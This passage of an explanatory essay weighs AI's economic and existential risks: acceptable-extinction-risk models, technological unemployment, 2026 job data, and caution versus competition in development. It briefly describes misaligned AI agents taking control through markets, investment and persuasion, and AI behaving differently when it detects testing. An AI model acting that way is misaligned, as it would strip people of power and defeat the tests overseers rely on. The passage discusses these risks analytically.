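Jones's calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, but humanity survives in the second. As Jones acknowledges, many people consider extinction far worse, and they would accept less risk than the table shows.

Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk in the model. With infinite consumption and $\theta$ at two, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. The increase occurs partly because births continue at the same rate, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.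 Both results assume that people must accept the risk now or never get the longer lives.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are already alive. If they have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could extend that to 1,400, then launching it at once raises their life expectancy as long as the risk $x$ of killing everyone satisfies

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

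which means any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal.

But patients decide about surgery for themselves, whereas the developers of superintelligence would decide for everyone. People would also disagree about how much risk to accept. If AI added 20 years to every life, the same formula would put the highest acceptable risk at 71% for someone with eight years left to live and 22% for a child with 70. In Jones's model, poor people would generally accept more risk than rich people, because extra income is worth more to them. Many people also care about things the formula leaves out. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom agreed with a reader that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician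 Olle Häggström calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent under present circumstances.

Going slower would only delay most of the gains, but people who die in the meantime, about 62 million a year, would miss them. Bostrom models the tradeoff between these deaths and the progress that safety research could make during the delay. Suppose that AI would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if launched today, that research cuts this risk by a tenth each year, and that 2.5% of people die each year. Waiting then saves more expected lives than it loses until the risk has fallen to about 20%, which takes about nine years. If research made no progress, waiting would usually only add deaths.

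To someone who also counts future generations, delaying AI by a few years is a very small loss compared with extinction. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, from this point of view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. But a pause helps only if people use the time to make AI safer, and if only careful developers pause, careless ones could take the lead.

Society can also spend money to reduce the risk of extinction. Jones (2025) points out that the response to COVID-19 in effect cost about 4% of GDP. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of extinction would be worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year.

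## Job loss, the size of the change and how to respond

Many people who think of human extinction as science fiction still worry that AI will take their jobs. Technological unemployment is lasting unemployment because machines outperform people at the work they could do. People often treat it as a near-term problem, and a productivity explosion as a distant one if it comes at all. Karnofsky questions that order in *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*. His argument has four steps:

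1. To leave many people lastingly unemployable, AI must outperform them at nearly every task that anyone would pay them to do.
2. AI that capable would be close to AI that can automate research, and might even come later.
3. A productivity explosion could therefore come at the same time as mass unemployment, or before it.
4. People who expect AI to cause job losses and little else are therefore expecting too small a change.

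### How much AI would have to do

Karnofsky expects that if AI replaced the more than three million truck drivers in the United States, they would find other work, as people have through centuries of automation. When he wrote, American unemployment was about where it had been 50 years earlier. People could still care for the sick, do delicate work with their hands, interview their neighbors for surveys or grow food on picturesque small farms. Some of these jobs might pay well, because a richer society would have more to spend on them. The drivers would run out of work only if AI and robots did all these jobs better too.

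This is convincing about what it takes to make a person permanently unemployable. But unemployment can stay high even if everyone finds work eventually. If a share $s$ of workers lose their jobs each month and a share $f$ of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at

$$u = \frac{s}{s+f}$$

With $s$ at 1% and $f$ at 25%, unemployment is 3.8%. If AI raised $s$ to 3% and people took twice as long to find a new job, unemployment would rise to 19%, even though the average unemployed person would be out of work for only eight months. It would stay that high as long as AI kept taking over work that quickly. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, almost 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed, although AI can affect only half of the economy's tasks.

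Karnofsky leaves temporary unemployment out of his argument because he sees no reason to think it would differ from the job losses that happen all the time. That is reasonable if AI replaces only truck drivers, but much less so if it takes over many kinds of work at once. AI could cause mass unemployment even before it can do nearly everything, if it takes over work faster than people can change jobs.

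### Research before caregiving

Karnofsky argues that AI and robots might need human-level language, logic, hand control and social skills to make even the least skilled tenth of people unemployable. Machines with all those abilities would probably be close to replacing scientists and engineers too. Research might even be automated first, because it may require less dexterity and social skill than caring for a patient. Karnofsky suspects that people who expect AI to replace low-skilled workers decades before scientists are assuming that the same things are hard for AI as for people.

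Events since then support his claim about the order. AI already does original research in mathematics and AI, while people still do nearly all caregiving. But laboratory sciences such as medicine still need people to do physical work, so automating all research may require robots that could also do many low-skilled jobs. In that case, full automation of research and mass unemployment could happen at about the same time.

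Automating research may also not cause an explosion if production still needs workers at every step. Growth could explode without mass job loss only if a little human work could support a very large amount of output. In the earlier weak-link calculation, output rises a hundredfold when AI does 90% of today's work and people move to the remaining 10%. If that rise took ten years, output would grow by an average of 58% a year.

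For a productivity explosion of this size, machines would have to take over about 1.9% of the remaining human work each month. Adding this to the 1% of jobs ordinarily lost each month gives an unemployment rate of about 10%, roughly the American peak after the 2008 financial crisis. So even an enormous explosion could leave most people employed, as long as those who lost their jobs could still find new work as quickly as they do in normal times.

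### Four combinations

| | Most people keep working | Mass job loss |
|---|---|---|
| **No explosion** | AI makes some work a little faster, as in 2026 | Machines replace workers but cost almost as much |
| **Explosion** | AI does 90% of today's work and people move to the rest | Robots build more robots and do nearly all the work |

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call machines that replace people without saving much money "so-so" technologies (*Automation and New Tasks*, 2019). Suppose a supermarket replaces a cashier who costs $40,000 a year with machines that cost $38,000. Even if the cashier finds equally useful work elsewhere, the economy gains only $2,000 a year. If companies did this to ten million American workers, output would rise by $20 billion, or less than 0.1%. If those workers never found other jobs, the country would be poorer, because it would be paying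 for machines to do what idle people could have done.

Job losses are a poor measure of how much AI has changed the economy. They can be large when output hardly grows and modest when it grows a hundredfold. In an automated economy, they could be the same whether output has doubled or grown a thousandfold.

People who lose their jobs could be worse off under the smaller change, though. A wave of so-so automation would leave many people in need and create little new wealth to support them, whereas a productivity explosion would make that support easy to afford.

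### What has happened to jobs so far

American unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, because 178,000 people left the workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Still, there were 1.09 job openings for every unemployed person in October, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026).

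Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026) cites official figures of 7.4 million layoffs of all kinds from 2023 to 2025, or about 205,000 a month. The count of AI layoffs misses companies that stop hiring instead. It may also include cuts that companies made to pay for AI, not because AI could do the work. In June, Goldman used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects.

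Building data centers has also created work, though the jobs end when the buildings are finished. Goldman estimates that related construction employment has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the industry's general trend since 2022. Monthly layoff figures are too erratic to show a trend. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 planned cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026).

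The clearest effect so far is on young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap arose mostly because companies hired fewer young people, not because young people lost their jobs. A general slump in those occupations would probably have hurt experienced workers too, which makes AI a more likely cause. However, companies in trouble also tend to cut entry-level hiring first.

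An earlier study by the Budget Lab at Yale, summarized in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, found that the mix of occupations had remained broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The two results are compatible because people in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce.

People who lose jobs to AI seem to have more trouble finding work again. Infobae describes a Goldman study of more than 15,000 people laid off between 2016 and 2025. The study classed people as probably displaced by AI if their occupation was exposed to AI, their industry had adopted it and their employer had eliminated the position. Since 2025, these workers have needed about a month longer than others to find a new job, and they were about ten percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later. These figures are rough because the classification is a guess, but they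 are some evidence against treating displacement by AI as ordinary job turnover, as Karnofsky did.

Call centers are a useful test because much of their work is routine conversation that AI can already handle. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that by October 2026, the number of call center workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year over year for eight straight quarters, after not doing so in any of the previous 62. In middle-income countries, about half of the workers who moved to other jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into the better-paid technical and software jobs that were still growing.

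Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call center employment was still growing fast in 2026, so some of the decline in rich countries could come from companies moving the work abroad. Even if AI caused all of the global decline, a 5% drop in almost three years is slow for a job so well suited to automation.

The current calm in the job market may be misleading. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that companies have historically waited for recessions to make layoffs due to automation. If they do so again, unemployment could rise suddenly without any recent advance in AI, which would make unemployment statistics a late and confusing signal of what AI can do.

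### Are unemployment and extinction the same problem?

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), Katja Grace, who studies how AI might develop, imagines AI agents that are better than people at everything and have different goals. Such agents might kill everyone deliberately, but they could also take control by more familiar means, such as earning more than people, investing better and beating them at politics and persuasion. Grace argues that unemployment would then be only the most visible part of a general loss of power. She finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and yet still compete successfully in politics.

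She accepts that AI could take people's jobs without harming them if it cared about them in the right way, and that extremely capable AI could exterminate people who still had jobs.

Retired people are another exception. They have no jobs, but they own property and vote, and the law protects both. The danger in Grace's scenario is that AI, or whoever controls it, would stop respecting people's property and votes. Unemployment makes that more likely by weakening people's bargaining power. But if AI obeyed its owners, power would move from workers to owners, which could be terrible without being a step toward extinction. Grace's argument also barely applies to layoffs at call centers, since a chatbot that answers billing questions has no plans of its own.

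In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to resemble earlier technologies that spread slowly and stayed under human control. If it does, they argue, mass job losses in particular occupations, rising inequality and concentrated power matter far more than catastrophes caused by misaligned AI. There are many historical examples of such harms, including the harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that further research could show whether it is.

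Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI that misunderstands instructions to fail simple tests long before anyone trusts it with important decisions. For example, people would soon stop using a robot that stole paper clips because it was told to fetch them quickly. This is a good response to the fear that AI will take orders too literally, but a weaker one to the fear that AI will behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the second problem an engineering one that AI can help solve.

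The slow decline of call centers fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how technology spreads better than the rapid automation of AI research does. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on Substack, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market of 2035, but objects that the labor market is the wrong measure of how much AI could change human life. Karnofsky makes the same point in his fourth step.

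### Probability times size

People who compare a likely harm with a less likely but much larger one often multiply each harm's probability by its size. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| | Lasting job loss | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 50% | 1% |
| People affected | 10 million | 8 billion |
| Expected number affected | 5 million | 80 million |
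| How much a program lowers the chance | 10 percentage points | 0.001 percentage points |
| Expected number the program helps | 1 million | 80,000 |

How much good a program does depends on how much it changes the odds as well as on the size of the problem. Extinction is 16 times as large a problem here as job loss, or more if death is worse than losing a job. But the program against job loss helps more people because it changes the odds much more. Which program is better depends on how many lost jobs are as bad as one death.

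Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there are no similar cases for AI catastrophes, and estimates of their probability differ by orders of magnitude. If the chance of extinction were 0.01% instead of 1%, the expected number of deaths in the table would fall to 800,000, well below the 5 million lost jobs. No one knows whether a given policy would raise or lower the risk, either. They add that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

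These are strong reasons to distrust precise answers, but governments still have to make a judgment, because one that spends nothing on preventing a catastrophe is also acting on a guess about its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor instead prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right.

Multiplying probabilities by stakes can also justify almost anything if the stakes are large enough. Suppose a stranger claims that a donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10<sup>20</sup> future lives. The expected gain is 100 million lives, more than any proven charity could offer, yet almost nobody would think it wise to donate.

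Karnofsky's claims don't depend on tiny odds. *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* puts the chance of something like PASTA this century at about two in three. If it comes, he sees at least an even chance that people as we know them will soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least an even chance that whatever replaces them could build a stable civilization across the galaxy. Together, these estimates imply at least about a one-in-three chance that people lose their central role, and a one-in-six chance that their replacements could also build such a civilization. The objection still applies to individuals, since one person's chance of altering such events may be very small.

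### Is this century special?

Karnofsky calculates that a randomly chosen century has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of being humanity's most important, though every generation has had people who thought they were living at the turning point of history. The calculation assumes that humanity's future will be as long as its past. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on how "human" is defined, so there would be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all.

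Karnofsky replies that this century was not chosen at random. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and people have been trying to build AI for less than one. If there is a 10% chance that a galaxy-wide civilization will begin in the next 100 centuries, the chance that it begins in any given one of them is about one in 1,000. Karnofsky admits that this is still only about a hundredth of his own estimate. By Bayes' rule, raising the probability from one in 1,000 to 15% takes evidence that is about 180 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

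Rapid growth can only be part of that evidence, because someone in 1900 could have cited it too. It narrows the candidates to the few centuries around and after the Industrial Revolution. The case for this particular century has to rest on AI, and AI's progress since 2021 has strengthened that case far more than any argument about economic history could.

Karnofsky answers several other suspicions in the same essay:

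Researchers have tried to build AGI since 1956 without success, but a few decades of failure don't rule out success soon. If that record were the only evidence, a simple rule would put the chance of success within $m$ more years, after $n$ years of failure, at $m/(n+m+1)$. With 65 years of failure by 2021, that is about 19% for the next 15 years. Davidson's more careful versions gave between 1% and 18% for AGI by 2036.

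Early over-optimism about AI is weak evidence against forecasts made half a century later. Expectations were probably too high from 1956 to 1973, but after that few experts predicted human-level AI any time soon. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about specialized commercial programs.

**Everyone says their own cause is hugely important.** Karnofsky agrees that most of them must be wrong, but says that people who really lived in the most important century would also be wrong to dismiss every such claim. He is right, but doubting these claims is still a good rule if it fails only one generation in a thousand. That doubt justifies demanding strong arguments, but it doesn't justify refusing to listen to them.

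One argument against transformative AI arriving soon is that economic growth should already be speeding up. Karnofsky found this reasonable enough to make him skeptical of transformative AI by 2036. Growth still shows no clear acceleration, but AI has advanced much faster than a skeptic would have expected.

Critics also complain that the central claim is too vague to test. Nobody has a way to measure whether this century is more important than the one in which people began to farm. Karnofsky's phrase "main force in world events" is clearer, but no statistic would show when people had stopped being that force. The objection doesn't affect narrower claims, such as that world output will grow by 30% a year once AI can do most work.

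Excitement about AI also helps the companies that sell it. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*. He wrote the essays four years earlier, and he disclosed that much of the research he relied on came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped run at the time. These interests are a reason to check his arguments carefully, but they don't show that any of them is wrong. AI companies can also gain from the opposite message, that their products will change little and put few people out of work.

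### A call to vigilance

Karnofsky ended his series with *Call to Vigilance* rather than a call to action, because he didn't know which actions would help and which would do harm. He thinks someone who concludes that this could be the most important century should sit down and think first, rather than rush in as they might on hearing of a possible billion-dollar company. He describes his own mood as a mixture of urgency, confusion and hesitation, and recommends neither excitement nor avoidance.

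In practice, vigilance means preparing to be useful later. Karnofsky suggests learning about AI, science policy and national security, moving into relevant work when the chance comes, and getting to know others with the same concerns. He also recommends doing the few things that clearly help now.

This advice suited 2021, when PASTA seemed likely to be decades away. It is riskier now because AI does a large part of the research at leading laboratories. People who wait for certainty may be too late to take some useful steps, such as the power-sharing agreements described earlier.

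### Caution or competition

In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), Karnofsky describes two views on what would help. People who favor caution worry about how the change happens. They think the worst outcome is misaligned AI, and the next worst is a scramble in which countries with very advanced technology race to outgrow or attack each other. They think it would be better if countries negotiated rules in advance, and best if countries delayed irreversible steps until people had decided together what future they wanted. People who favor competition worry about who develops transformative AI first, since that government or company could make many of the decisions that follow.

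Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, which they call resilience, differs from both. It aims to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

| Approach | Main worry | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | Developers rush, or rivals fight over new technology | Discourage heavy spending on AI development, think hard before publishing research, build trust between major powers |
| Competition | The wrong government or company leads | Speed up AI in the countries and companies they trust most |
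| Resilience | People misuse AI, or a few gain too much power from it | Strengthen defenses and safety nets, spread access to AI, promote competition among developers |

The recommendations conflict. Making powerful models widely available prevents a few companies from controlling them, but it also makes dangerous AI harder to contain. Racing ahead of a rival may put a better government in charge, but it leaves less time to make AI safe.

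Whether to rush AI development to stay ahead of a rival country depends on how much danger haste adds and how much worse the rival's lead would be. Suppose someone values a future led by the country they trust at 100, one led by its rival at 50, and one controlled by misaligned AI at 0. At a careful pace, the risk of misaligned AI is 10%, and if it is avoided, each country is equally likely to lead. The expected value is 0.9 × 75, or 67.5. Rushing raises the trusted country's chance of leading to 60% but the risk of misaligned AI to 13%. The expected value is then 0.87 × 80, or 69.6, so rushing is slightly better. If the rival's future were worth 90 instead, the careful pace would be better, at 85.5 against 83.5.

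Karnofsky thinks both approaches matter but worries that people will overrate competition. Beating a rival is more exciting than avoiding an accident that would hurt everyone, and people are often too sure which side deserves to win. Speeding up AI can also make them rich. In the example, a person who exaggerated the rival's faults would choose to rush when caution was better.

The most important unknown is how hard it is to make AI do what people intend. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%. People with very low estimates have little reason to slow AI development, while those with very high estimates have little reason to care who develops it first.

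A few actions make sense across most of that range. Karnofsky recommends technical research on alignment, research on the open strategic questions, and efforts to make governments more thoughtful and inclusive. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and better public information about how people use AI. Support for people who lose their jobs also makes sense, because they would need it whether or not growth exploded.
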